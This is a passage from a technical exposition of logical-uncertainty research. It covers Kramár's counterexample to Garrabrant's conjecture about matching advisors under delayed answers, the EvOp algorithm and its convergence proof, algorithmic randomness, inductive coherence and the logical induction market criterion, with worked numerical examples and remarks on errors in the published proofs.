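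This is because a learner gains very little by predicting a value between those of A₁ and A₂. If the answers are like fair coin flips, a learner that always predicts 1/2 keeps gaining 0.059 per item over the advisors at 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Its average gain over A₁ or A₂ is about 2/(n + 3)² at item n, which adds up to only 0.90 over the infinite sequence. An adversary can therefore balance the 0s and 1s for as long as it likes while letting the learner gain almost nothing.

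The learner can still fall behind without limit. The distance between the advisors at item n is d(n) = 2/(n + 3), and the sum of these distances is infinite. If a learner always predicts 1/2 and the adversary makes every answer 1, the learner's badness relative to A₂ is about 25 after a million items and grows roughly as 2 ln n.

To defeat every learner, the adversary needs a more flexible plan. It makes the answer 0 if the learner's prediction is at or above A₂, and 1 if it is at or below A₁, so the learner can't gain by going outside that range. Inside the range, let x be the learner's position, from 0 at A₁ to 1 at A₂. The table gives the probability that each advisor assigned to the true answer, minus the probability that the learner assigned to it:

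| Answer | A₁'s probability minus the learner's | A₂'s probability minus the learner's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x · d(n) | +(1 − x) · d(n) |
| 0 | +x · d(n) | −(1 − x) · d(n) |

The learner's shortfall relative to an advisor is the running total of that advisor's column. The learner's badness is about twice this shortfall, because the slope of the logarithm at 1/2 is 2. The total error in this approximation never exceeds 1.2, however long the sequence is, so the adversary only has to make one of the shortfalls tend to infinity.

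The adversary again works in exponentially growing blocks. It calculates all the learner's predictions for a block in advance, then adds up (1 − x) · d(n) over the block to measure how far the learner stays below A₂.

1. If this total is at least 1, the adversary makes every answer in the block 1. The shortfall relative to A₂ rises by at least 1.
2. If the total is less than 1, the learner is staying very close to A₂. The adversary picks the items where x is highest and makes those answers 0. In block k, it picks as many as it can without reducing the shortfall relative to A₂ by more than 1/(k(k − 1)).
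3. It balances the 0s and 1s on the rest of that block so that neither shortfall changes much.

In the sixth block, which starts at item 1,097, the distances between the advisors add up to about 2,178. If the learner stays less than 1 below A₂ in total, it must be more than 2,177 above A₁ in total. The adversary can reduce the shortfall relative to A₂ by up to 1/30, and in return it raises the shortfall relative to A₁ by at least 68. Balancing the other answers changes either shortfall by at most 0.06, the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is why the finite total of the squares matters.

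Across all blocks, the reductions in step 2 total at most 1. So if the adversary uses step 1 infinitely often, the shortfall relative to A₂ tends to infinity. Otherwise, the adversary uses steps 2 and 3 in every block from some point on, and the shortfall relative to A₁ rises by at least 1 in every sufficiently late block. This shortfall never drops by more than 1 within such a block, so it also tends to infinity, and the learner is bad in both cases.

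The posted proof overlooks the simple case of a learner that copies A₂ exactly. It assumes that the adversary uses up nearly all of the permitted reduction in step 2, which is impossible against this learner. The adversary can instead make the whole block 0s, which raises the shortfall relative to A₁ by more than the proof requires.

Kramár's pair shows that no learner can match every countable list of advisors, even though the conjecture was false. Both advisors are very easy to compute, so they would appear on any list of all reasonably fast programs.

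The losses are tiny, however. A learner that copied the wrong one of these two advisors on every item would be only about 52 behind after a million items, or 0.00005 per item. Garrabrant's definition does not distinguish this slow, endless loss from a loss of 0.693 on every item, though the difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a prediction method.

### Looking for undefeated programs

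Garrabrant's follow-up problem removes the delay in the answers and limits the predictors' computing time. Each predictor is a program together with a number k. Given n, the program has n^k steps to output a probability for item n. If it doesn't finish in time, its prediction counts as 1/2.

One predictor defeats another if its lead over the other tends to infinity. Garrabrant asked whether there is an algorithm A that takes the first n answers and outputs a predictor, such that on every sequence with an undefeated predictor, A eventually outputs only undefeated ones. There is no limit on how long A can take, and it doesn't have to settle on a single predictor.

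Such an algorithm would suit a reasoner whose answers come late, since the reasoner could run it on the answers available so far and use the predictor it names for much later items. The algorithm also doesn't have to match every advisor, which would be impossible, because A can name any predictor on a sequence where all of them are defeated.

Choosing the predictor with the lowest loss so far wouldn't work. For any n, some program contains a table of the first n answers and outputs 1/2 after that. It has no loss on the first n items, but that isn't evidence that its later predictions will be good. A natural remedy is to penalize program length.

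This remedy can work for random sequences. Suppose the answers come from a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/√2, about 0.7071. A predictor that always outputs 0.707 defeats one that always outputs 0.7, and one that always outputs 0.7071 defeats that predictor in turn. Every fraction has a closer one that defeats it, so A must eventually stop naming predictors that always output the same fraction. A program that calculates 1/√2 to more and more decimal places as n grows is undefeated with probability 1. With a suitable length penalty, A would eventually name only predictors practically indistinguishable from that program, because a fraction close enough to compete with it takes more and more digits to write down.

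But Garrabrant's problem requires success on every sequence with an undefeated predictor, including sequences designed by an adversary to keep the lead changing. An undefeated predictor might be far behind most of the time and catch up only at rare moments, and A would have to recognise it from a finite number of answers. Garrabrant said he would also welcome a solution for the easier case in which some polynomial-time predictor withstands exponential-time rivals. No solution to either version seems to have appeared.

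## Comparing advisors only after the answers arrive

Kramár's converging advisors show that no learner can keep up with every list of advisors when an adversary chooses the answers. Garrabrant and colleagues obtained a positive result by making the answers random and requiring the learner only to match an advisor that gives the true probabilities. Their algorithm, EvOp (from "eventually optimal"), finds such an advisor by judging advisors on a few widely spaced predictions and ignoring the rest of the evidence.

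### A random environment with missing answers

An environment in this model is a probability distribution over pairs of infinite sequences: the outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, which are the true answers, and the observations. Each observation is a finite list of item numbers with their outcomes, and may be empty. Answers can arrive in any order, and some may never arrive, but those that do are always correct. As in Garrabrant's game, the model represents a reasoner's limited computing time only by the answers that are still missing.

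An advisor uses the observations so far to either predict item n or abstain. Because advisors can abstain, they can specialize. In the sequence that mixes digits of pi with facts about which programs halt, a specialist could assign a probability of 10% to each pi entry and abstain on the others. The list of advisors can be infinite as long as it is countable, and at least one advisor must predict every item so that the learner always has an advisor to follow.

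The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature ρ, and its slope must stay below some constant κ. Squared loss on yes-no questions meets both conditions, with ρ = 2 and κ = 2. Log loss meets them only if predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

An advisor is Bayes-optimal if it has these two properties:

1. With probability 1, the answer to every item it predicts eventually arrives.
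2. Each of its predictions minimises the expected loss, given the observations available at the time.

Under squared loss, an optimal advisor therefore gives the true probability of a "yes" given those observations, and any two optimal advisors agree whenever both make a prediction.

The advantage of a random environment over a fixed sequence, such as the digits of pi, is that its distribution determines the correct probability regardless of which advisors are on the list. In the environment of repeated coins, for example, 1/2 is the optimal probability for every item.

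### Waiting for an answer before the next test

The gamblers in that environment can make a million predictions about a single flip and gain a million times if they are right. EvOp prevents this by comparing advisors on an independent subsequence, a selection of items in which each answer arrives before the advisors predict the next item. The outcomes may still be statistically dependent, even closely related, but an optimal advisor will already have the earlier answer and can take it into account.

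To compare advisor i with advisor j, EvOp uses a whole number m that sets how large a disagreement has to be. It goes through the items in order:

1. It finds an item that both advisors predict, with predictions that differ by more than 1/m. This becomes the test item.
2. It waits for the answer to the test item and ignores all other items in the meantime.
3. When the answer arrives, it adds the test item to the subsequence and returns to step 1, starting from the next item.

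The published pseudocode has two slips here. It outputs the step at which the answer arrived instead of the test item, and it replaces the test item whenever a new disagreement occurs, even if EvOp is still waiting for the answer. With the repeated coins, two advisors that always disagree would trigger a replacement at every step, and EvOp would never complete a test after the first. The paper's definition of an independent subsequence and its proofs require the procedure above.

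EvOp can also get stuck if the answer to a test item never arrives. This can happen when it compares two poor advisors, but not when one of the two is optimal. EvOp tests advisors only on items that both predict, and the answers to all of an optimal advisor's predictions eventually arrive.

### From test items to a choice

For each pair of advisors and each m, EvOp adds up the following over the completed tests:

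score(i, j, m) = Σ [ loss of i − loss of j − ρε/(2m²) ]

A low score is good for advisor i. The constant ε can be any number between 0 and 1, and the term containing it gives advisor i a small advantage in each test. These advantages add up, so the total lead a rival needs over advisor i grows with the number of tests.

EvOp then works out how badly advisor i does against its most damaging rival:

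worst(i) = max over j ≥ 1 and m ≥ 0 of [ i − j − m + score(i, j, m) ]

Among the advisors that predict the current item, EvOp copies the one with the lowest worst-case score. When m is 0, it treats 1/m as infinite, so there are no tests and the score is zero.

The terms i, j and m are handicaps. An advisor far down the list starts with a worse score, and a rival far down the list has to win by more before it counts against anyone. Without them, some advisor on a long list would always look perfect by luck. For example, there are 1,048,576 ways to answer 20 yes-no questions, so a list with an advisor for each way includes one that gets all 20 right. If the questions are fair coin flips, that advisor beats a constant 1/2 by only 5 points of squared loss. That lead makes no difference to EvOp if the advisor is number 500,000 on the list.

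Both searches end even if the list is infinite. Choosing j = 1 and m = 0 always gives i − 1, so worst(i) is at least i − 1. Losses are never negative, so a rival can't beat advisor i by more than advisor i's own total loss on the items with known answers. Any pair whose j + m exceeds that total by more than 1 therefore gives a result below i − 1, and EvOp can ignore it. The lower bound of i − 1 also limits the search for the best advisor. If advisor 5 has a worst-case score of 12, EvOp doesn't have to look beyond advisor 13, because every later advisor has a worst-case score above 12.

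This assumes that EvOp can detect when an advisor abstains. If the advisors are programs with a time limit, EvOp can run each one until the limit and check whether it has produced a prediction.

### Always heads against one half

Suppose the environment is the one with repeated coins, advisor 1 always gives heads a probability of 1, and advisor 2 always gives it 1/2. Their predictions differ by exactly 1/2, so the smallest m that allows a test is 3. With squared loss and ε = 1/2, the small advantage is 1/18 per test, or about 0.056. Each test changes the scores as follows:

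| Result of the tested coin | Loss of always heads | Loss of 1/2 | Change in score of always heads | Change in score of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 0.25 | −0.306 | +0.194 |
| Tails | 1 | 0.25 | +0.694 | −0.806 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.194 | −0.306 |

The gambler's score gets worse by about 0.19 per test on average. The gambler can no longer recover its losses with one lucky coin, because EvOp tests each coin at most once, even if the coin determines a billion items.

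EvOp still starts by following the gambler, whose worst-case score is 0, compared with 1 for the advisor at 1/2. As a rival with m = 3, the advisor at 1/2 can raise the gambler's worst-case score to the gambler's score in the tests minus 4 (1 − 2 − 3 = −4). This exceeds 1 only when the gambler's score in the tests exceeds 5, which takes more than 25 tests on average.

Those tests are extremely far apart. Under the paper's rule, observation n contains the first log₁₀(0.9n) outcomes, rounded up to a whole number. Outcome 1 therefore arrives at step 2, outcome 2 at step 12 and outcome 3 at step 112. EvOp starts each new test one step after the previous answer arrives:

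| Test | Test item | Coin | Step at which the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 112 |
| 3 | 113 | 4 | about 1.1 × 10^112 |
| 4 | about 1.1 × 10^112 | 114 | a number with about 10^112 digits |

Garrabrant and colleagues say there are at least 10^i steps before the ith test item. This is too high for the first two gaps, which are 2 and 110 steps, but the later gaps are far larger than 10^i. If each new test started in the same step as the previous answer, the test items would be 1, 2, 12 and 111,111,111,112, and the next item's number would have about 111 billion digits.

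Much of this slowness comes from the rule for revealing outcomes. If all of a coin's outcomes arrived as soon as its last item had passed, EvOp could complete one test per coin. Even then, the answer to the 26th test would arrive only at a step whose number has 26 digits.

### Why an optimal advisor wins

The main theorem is that if the list contains a Bayes-optimal advisor, the difference between EvOp's loss and that advisor's loss tends to zero on the items the advisor predicts. The proof shows that EvOp's predictions on those items also converge to the advisor's with probability 1. MIRI described the result as eventually giving the "right" probabilities on every predictable subsequence. If two specialists are each optimal for a different kind of item, EvOp converges to each specialist on the kind it predicts. EvOp doesn't have to be told which items belong together, because each specialist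 predicts only its own kind.

The proof first shows that an optimal advisor's worst-case score stays bounded. With squared loss, suppose the optimal advisor predicts q, a rival predicts q + d, and the outcome x is 1 or 0. The optimal advisor's loss minus the rival's is

(x − q)² − (x − q − d)² = 2(x − q)d − d²

The term 2(x − q)d reflects luck and averages zero, because q is the true probability given everything known when the advisors made their predictions. The term −d² always favours the optimal advisor. For other losses, strong convexity gives a similar term, with at least (ρ/2)d² in place of d².

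The rival's luck is like the money of a gambler who starts an unfavourable game with one dollar. After each test, the money is multiplied by e raised to half the difference in loss. For the always-heads gambler against 1/2, this factor is 1.13 on heads and 0.69 on tails, for an average of 0.91. To be 10 points ahead, the gambler would need e^5 dollars, or about $148. The chance of having that much at any given time is at most 1 in 148, because the average amount never exceeds one dollar.

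This argument depends on waiting for each answer, because each new test then gives the rival another chance of losing what it has won.

The handicaps keep the rivals' combined chances small, even if there are infinitely many rivals. A rival at position j has to gain an extra j points, which multiplies the bound on its chance of success by e^(−j/2) with squared loss. These factors add up to 1.54 over all j ≥ 1, and the same holds for m. The chance that any rival ever raises the optimal advisor's worst-case score above a given level therefore goes to zero as the level rises.

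One inequality in the published proof is reversed. The proof bounds a rival's chance of success over all tests using a factor assumed to be largest when m = 1, but the factor grows roughly as m². With squared loss and ε = 1/2, it is about 4.5 for m = 1 and 36.5 for m = 3. The conclusion still holds because the handicap for m shrinks the bound exponentially, which outweighs this growth.

The small advantage in each test isn't strictly necessary either. Ville's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches a given amount, not just at one particular time. With squared loss, it implies that an optimal advisor at position z has less than a 0.6% chance of ever having a worst-case score above z + 12, even if ε is zero.

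The proof then shows that the worst-case score of a persistently wrong advisor grows without limit. Suppose advisor j differs from the optimal advisor by at least δ infinitely often, on items that both predict. For any m with 1/m less than δ, EvOp completes infinitely many tests between them. In each test, advisor j loses on average at least ρ/(2m²) more than the optimal advisor, and the small advantage offsets only a fraction ε of this minimum. With squared loss, m = 3 and ε = 1/2, advisor j's score rises by an average of at least 0.056 per test. The always-heads gambler's average is higher, at 0.194, because its predictions differ from 1/2 by more than the minimum of 1/3. Good luck can delay this rise, but with probability 1 it can't delay it forever.

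These two results prove the theorem. Let B be a number that the optimal advisor's worst-case score never exceeds. EvOp never chooses an advisor with a score above B on an item that the optimal advisor predicts. Every advisor beyond position B + 1 has a score above B, so EvOp chooses from only finitely many advisors on these items. Any of them that keep disagreeing with the optimal advisor by some fixed amount eventually have scores above B as well. The rest either converge to the optimal advisor's predictions or stop predicting the same items, so EvOp's predictions also converge to the optimal advisor's.

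### How long convergence takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give a time bound under stronger assumptions. The list is finite, every advisor predicts every item, and each of the other advisors keeps differing from the optimal one by more than 1/m. The bound uses two functions:

- g(t) is a step by which the answer to item t has arrived.
- h(t) is a step by which each of the other advisors has disagreed with the optimal advisor again after step t.

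EvOp alternately waits for an answer and for a disagreement, so the time needed for t tests is the result of starting at 1 and applying g and then h, repeated t times. With probability at least 1 − p, EvOp's predictions are identical to the optimal advisor's from some step N onwards. The number of tests needed to reach N grows in proportion to log(1/p), which appears as log p in the paper.

In Garrabrant's original game, the answer to item t arrives just after step e^t. If the advisors always disagree, applying this delay repeatedly from step 1 gives steps of about 3, 15 and 3.8 million, then a step number with 1.7 million digits. Each extra test adds a level to this tower of exponents. Each hundredfold reduction in the chance of failure, such as from 1% to 0.01%, adds the same number of levels.

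The constants in the bound are also very loose. For the always-heads gambler and the advisor at 1/2, the formula in the proof requires about 6,700 tests to be 99% sure that EvOp has settled on 1/2. A direct estimate from the odds of coin flips gives about 80. Neither number of tests is reachable, because the fifth test item already has about 10^112 digits.

Before step N, the only limit on EvOp's total loss is the maximum loss per item multiplied by the number of items. If some answers never arrive, no finite g covers every item, and the time bound doesn't apply. The authors write that calling their bounds "weak" is an understatement. They note that Joulani and colleagues get much better bounds when the average delay is finite, but say they didn't know what assumptions would suit delays that keep growing.

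Later research on unbounded delays hasn't removed this difficulty. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adjust the size of its updates as answers arrive, even when the delay has no fixed limit. The adjustment depends on how large the slopes of its past losses have been. The learner measures these slopes for the answers it has received and assumes the largest possible value for those still missing. This works well if few answers are missing. At the millionth item of Garrabrant's game, however, the learner would have 13 measured values and would have to assume the largest value for nearly a million others.

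### When no advisor is optimal

The theorem gives no guarantee if no advisor on the list is optimal, even if one is very close to optimal. Suppose every item is a separate fair coin flip, and answers arrive with the delays of Garrabrant's original game. For two advisors that always disagree, the test items are then items 1, 4 and 56, followed by one whose number has 25 digits. Let advisor A predict 0 on the test items and 1/2 on everything else, and let advisor B always predict 0.8.

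The two advisors always disagree, by 0.8 on the test items and by 0.3 elsewhere. Whatever m is, EvOp either never tests them or tests them on exactly the items where A predicts 0. On those items, A's average loss is 0.5 and B's is 0.34, so EvOp eventually settles on B permanently. Yet A is optimal on all but a vanishing share of items, while B incurs an extra loss of 0.09 per item on average.

Adding an advisor that always predicts 1/2 would fix this example, because that advisor is optimal on the test items too. Choosing test items at random might also help. The draft repair of Solomonoff induction did this to stop programs from behaving well only when tested. But Garrabrant and colleagues left open the general problem of converging to the best available advisor when none is optimal. Garrabrant's *Another Concise Open Problem* seeks undefeated programs, which doesn't require an optimal advisor,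 but it compares programs by their total losses on a fixed sequence.

### Why an adversary can still win

The theorem is compatible with the proof that no learner can match the two converging advisors in the comments on *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*. Once the learner is fixed, the adversary's answers form a fixed sequence, and the only optimal predictions are the actual answers, given with certainty. Both advisors' predictions approach 1/2, so neither advisor is optimal and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

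Suppose the adversary always contradicts EvOp. An advisor that predicted the adversary's answers correctly would be optimal, and EvOp would have to converge to it. But the advisor would have to run EvOp to know the answers. If the advisor were itself on the list, EvOp would have to run it in turn, and the calculation would be circular. If the advisors have a time limit, EvOp takes too long for any of them to run.

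EvOp can fail even against two constant advisors, one that always predicts 1/3 and one that always predicts 2/3, although Kramár's learner can match them. If these are the only advisors on the list, EvOp copies one of them on every item, and any learner that does this performs badly on some sequence.

EvOp can also fall behind an optimal advisor without limit in a random environment, even though its predictions converge. Suppose again that each item is an independent fair coin flip, with the delays of Garrabrant's game. Advisor 1 predicts 1/2 + 1/ln(n + 8) for item n, which starts at about 0.96 and slowly approaches 1/2. Advisor 2 always predicts 1/2, which is optimal.

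For any m, the two advisors differ by more than 1/m only on items before e^m. The delays are so long that EvOp can complete only a few tests on those items. Advisor 2 can gain at most one point per test, which is never enough to overcome its handicap of m. Advisor 1's worst-case score therefore stays at 0, and EvOp follows it forever. After a million items, EvOp's expected total squared loss is about 6,200 higher than the optimal advisor's, and the difference tends to infinity. The theorem still holds because the extra loss per item tends to zero.

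## From random sequences back to mathematics

EvOp converges to an optimal advisor when the answers are generated at random. But the 10^100th digit of pi is determined by computation, so the only optimal prediction is the correct digit, which an advisor with a short time limit can't compute. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore asked whether their result holds for fixed sequences that only look random. They used algorithmic randomness, a branch of mathematics that defines when a single fixed sequence counts as random.

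### Randomness without chance

The oldest definition comes from the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf. He calls a sequence of 0s and 1s random if it has every property that fair coin flips have with probability 1 and that a program can check. For example, the share of 1s must approach 1/2.

A program checks such a property by looking for evidence against it. For each k, it lists possible openings of a sequence, and the probability that a sequence of coin flips begins with at least one of them must be at most 1/2^k. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with an opening on the kth list. A random sequence passes every such test.

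The convergence result carries over in three steps:

1. When chance produces the answers, two things hold with probability 1. An optimal advisor's worst-case score stays bounded, and the score of any advisor that keeps disagreeing with it grows without limit.
2. If the advisors are programs, another program can check both properties.
3. Martin-Löf random sequences therefore have both properties, and the proof that EvOp converges needs nothing else.

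Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random, so EvOp, with all programs as advisors, would converge to optimal predictions of them. But no program can find a pattern in these digits, so the optimal prediction is always 1/2, which a learner could make without consulting any advisors.

A sequence of facts that a reasoner can eventually compute is never random in this sense. For example, one such sequence records whether each decimal of pi is even. For every k, a program can compute the first k entries and make them the only opening on its kth list. Coin flips would produce that opening with probability 1/2^k, which is within the limit. The sequence begins with the opening on every list, so it fails the test. The same argument applies to every sequence that a program can compute.

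This test needs a lot of time, however. Suppose the nth entry records whether the 10^n-th decimal digit of pi is even. To list the first 20 entries, the program has to compute the 10^20th digit. If it were allowed only k³ steps for its kth list, it would have 8,000 steps for this one, far too few for any known method. The sequence might therefore pass every test with that time limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a definition of this kind, one that defines randomness relative to a limited class of predictors, such as those that run in polynomial time, but they didn't know of a satisfactory one. The obvious candidate requires a sequence to have every property that random sequences have with probability 1 and that some predictor in the class can check. They expected EvOp to work on such sequences, because an advisor that kept beating the optimal one would show that the sequence lacks one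 of these properties.

That argument has a gap, because a predictor with the same time limit as the advisors may not be able to find out whether one advisor keeps beating another. It would have to run both, wait for the answers and add up the scores.

### Why accurate frequencies can be incoherent

A better definition of randomness would not make EvOp's probabilities logically consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two statements about a computation: that it will halt and output 1, and that it will either output something else or never halt. Exactly one is true, so a good reasoner should give them probabilities that sum to about 1. They saw no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities to do so.

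EvOp treats the two statements as separate items and may copy a different advisor for each. If the two advisors compare the program with different classes of programs, EvOp could give the statements 40% and 50%, which sum to only 90%, even if each number is an accurate frequency for its class.

In a random environment, optimal advisors with the same observations would not disagree like this, because they would all give the true probabilities. But there may be no optimal advisor for statements about halting, because if a program never halts, running it never shows that.

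### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from logic instead of frequencies. Full coherence requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem. It also requires that whenever two statements provably can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No algorithm can meet this standard at any finite time. Coherence in the limit is easier, but it doesn't constrain a reasoner's probability for a theorem until the reasoner finds a proof.

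Their solution was to require coherence along sequences of statements that a program can write down quickly, even if the proofs are extremely long. The program must output the nth statement within a time polynomial in n. Let Mₙ(A) be the reasoner's probability for statement A at stage n. The reasoner is inductively coherent if it meets these conditions:

1. Its probability for a contradiction approaches 0.
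2. Mₙ(Aₙ) converges whenever each statement in the sequence provably implies the next.
3. Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1 whenever it is provable, for every n, that exactly one of the three statements is true.

To apply the third condition to the pair of statements about halting, let Aₙ be the statement that the nth program halts and outputs 1, let Bₙ be its negation, and let Cₙ be a contradiction. The probability of Cₙ approaches 0, so the probabilities of Aₙ and Bₙ must approach a sum of 1, whether or not the program ever halts. If Aₙ is a theorem and Bₙ and Cₙ are both contradictions, the same condition makes the probability of Aₙ approach 1. An inductively coherent reasoner therefore learns to believe any quickly generated list of theorems, even though it may be far from able to prove each one when it first has to judge it.

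Garrabrant, Fallenstein and their co-authors also gave an algorithm that meets all three conditions. It samples programs that list true statements and discards any that contradict what it has already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that the algorithm accepts it. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* criticises this method.

At stage n, the algorithm searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n. It also rejects a set of statements if, for some statement A, it would have to reject the set both with A added and with not-A added. This prevents it from reaching a point where it can accept neither A nor not-A. At late stages it almost always accepts exactly one of the two, so their probabilities sum to nearly 1.

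The algorithm is only a proof that inductive coherence is possible. At stage n it uses 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, and a direct calculation of the probabilities would have to go through every possible combination of those bits. Stage 3 uses 64 bits, which have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and stage 5 uses 1,024 bits, which have more than 10^308.

It also has no known way to learn frequencies. Its inventors acknowledged that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to give a 10% probability to the 10^100th digit of pi being a 7.

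In April 2016, MIRI left open whether one algorithm could achieve both coherence and accurate frequencies. Adjusting EvOp's probabilities afterwards would not be enough. Rescaling 40% and 50% to about 44% and 56% makes that pair consistent, but each statement is also logically related to infinitely many others, and the reasoner can't prove most of these relations in time.

### A market in statements

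Garrabrant and colleagues answered MIRI's question in September 2016 with *Logical Induction*. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means that traders can buy shares from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, for 50 cents each (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017).

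A slow process of deduction outputs more theorems each day. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader has one possible net worth for each way of marking statements true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

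Suppose a market always charges 50 cents for a share in 1 + 1 = 2, and the deductive process outputs this theorem on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day could be down $4.50 on day 9. On day 10, the trader owns ten shares worth $10 that cost $5, and gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader's gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed $4.50, so this market is not a logical inductor.

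The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the demand that no bookmaker should have a guaranteed profit. A bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can still win ninety cents from a logical inductor that hasn't. The criterion only excludes strategies that use limited computation to win an unbounded amount of money while risking a fixed amount.

A market must also price statements about its own prices. One such statement is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, no price would stop it trading. *Logical Induction* therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one then does neither at some price in between.

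Garrabrant and colleagues use this to build a logical inductor. They combine traders into a single "supertrader", adding more each day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader can gain almost nothing.

### How traders enforce coherence and frequencies

If the prices of the two statements about halting kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each. Exactly one share pays a dollar, so the trader would gain ten cents per pair, even if nobody ever learned which statement was true. A logical inductor's prices for such pairs must therefore approach a total of $1. The same holds for any fixed number of quickly generated sequences of statements when it is provable that exactly one of the statements at each position is true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors meet all the conditions of inductive coherence.

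Frequencies require a different strategy, because any one bet can lose. Suppose a market prices certain statements at 60 cents, but only half of them are true. A trader who sells a share gains 60 cents if the statement is false and loses 40 cents if it is true. Suppose the trader starts with $1 and always sells 0.4 shares per dollar of current wealth. Each true statement multiplies the trader's wealth by 0.84, and each false one multiplies it by 1.24. After 100 settled bets, half of them on true statements, the trader has about $7.67, and after 1,000, about $700 million.

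This only works if the trader waits for each bet to pay out. If it placed ten such bets at once and a single digit of pi settled them all, it could lose $1.60 after starting with $1. To limit its losses, it has to cap the total it has at stake on unsettled statements. A long run of predictions about the same hidden fact therefore can't make a trader rich, just as it can't help an always-heads gambler win EvOp's comparisons.

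The limit on losses also explains why a logical inductor can exist even though no learner can keep up with both of Kramár's converging advisors. In his proof, an advisor can build its lead over enormous blocks of predictions before any answers arrive. A trader who bet in proportion to the advisors' disagreement with the market would have to risk more and more money in each block. This trader's losses have no fixed limit, so the criterion does not require the market to withstand it.

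### The theorems and their timing

*Logical Induction* has its own definition of sequences that look random to a reasoner with limited time. A program assigns each statement in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights have to add up to infinity. A weight of 1 selects a statement and a weight of 0 ignores it. The program works in polynomial time, and its weights can depend continuously on the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting w, the weighted share of true statements

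Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ wᵢTᵢ / Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ wᵢ

converges to p, where Tᵢ is 1 if statement i is a theorem and 0 if its negation is.

This is close to the notion that Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor lacked, but it is weaker because it only requires a sequence to have the right frequency in every selection, not every property that random sequences have with probability 1.

The theorem is that if a quickly generated sequence of provable or disprovable statements is pseudorandom with frequency p, a logical inductor's price for statement n on day n converges to p. For example, take a sequence of digits very far into pi. If no efficient method can select digits from it among which 7s have an unusual frequency, the price of "this digit is a 7" will approach ten cents. The price of each statement still eventually goes to $0 or $1, once the market can settle it.

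The definition excludes some sequences that a good predictor should handle. One example in *Logical Induction* replaces each coin in the repeated-coins environment with a late digit of pi, so whether that digit is even or odd decides the truth of a whole block of statements. If the digits happen to alternate between even and odd, the share of true statements keeps swinging between about 9% and 91% instead of converging to 50%.

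Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow a weaker condition, and cite the paper on unbounded delays to justify it. Let f(n) be a later day than n, for example a day by which the answer to statement n is available. The function f can grow very fast, but a program has to be able to compute f(n) in a time polynomial in f(n). A weighting is f-patient if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

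Σᵢ₌ₙ^f(n) wᵢ ≤ C

If f(n) always falls after the end of the current block, a patient weighting can give a block of a million statements a total weight of at most C. EvOp's test items satisfy the patience condition with C = 1 if each has a weight of 1 and the answers arrive in order, because EvOp never starts a new test while waiting for an answer.

The stronger theorem also allows the correct probability pₙ to change from statement to statement. It requires that, for some f, the weighted average of pᵢ − Tᵢ goes to zero under every patient weighting of the kind described above. The numbers pₙ must also be efficiently computable from the market's prices. A logical inductor's price for statement n on day n then gets arbitrarily close to pₙ. In the example with repeated digits, the price approaches 50 cents if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. As with EvOp, only the comparison is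 limited to sparse selections, and the conclusion holds for every late statement.

A separate theorem covers statements that may not look random at all. It concerns the market's bias, the weighted average of the price minus the truth:

Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ wᵢ(Pᵢ − Tᵢ) / Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ wᵢ

where Pᵢ is the price of statement i on day i. The bias goes to zero if the weighting selects only from days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a program can work out whether statement f(n) is true in a time proportional to f(n + 1). A trader can then find out how one selected prediction turned out before the next one is due. If statement n takes e^n steps to settle, the selected days could be 3, 21 and then about 1.3 billion.

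Without this feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and it can be large in between. Garrabrant's original definition of a good learner has the same weakness. Even with good feedback, zero bias means only that the errors average out to zero. A market that charged 50 cents for every statement could be unbiased on a sequence that alternated between true and false, but a trader who noticed the alternation would exploit the market by choosing a different weighting.

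### What logical induction costs

In logical induction, unlike in the delayed prediction game, the statements have logical content and the reasoner can revise its probability for each one every day. The theorems guarantee that prices will eventually be within, say, one cent of the right value, but they give no useful limit on how long this takes.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days yields another logical inductor. A logical inductor's prices could therefore be nonsense for the first 10^100 days and still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

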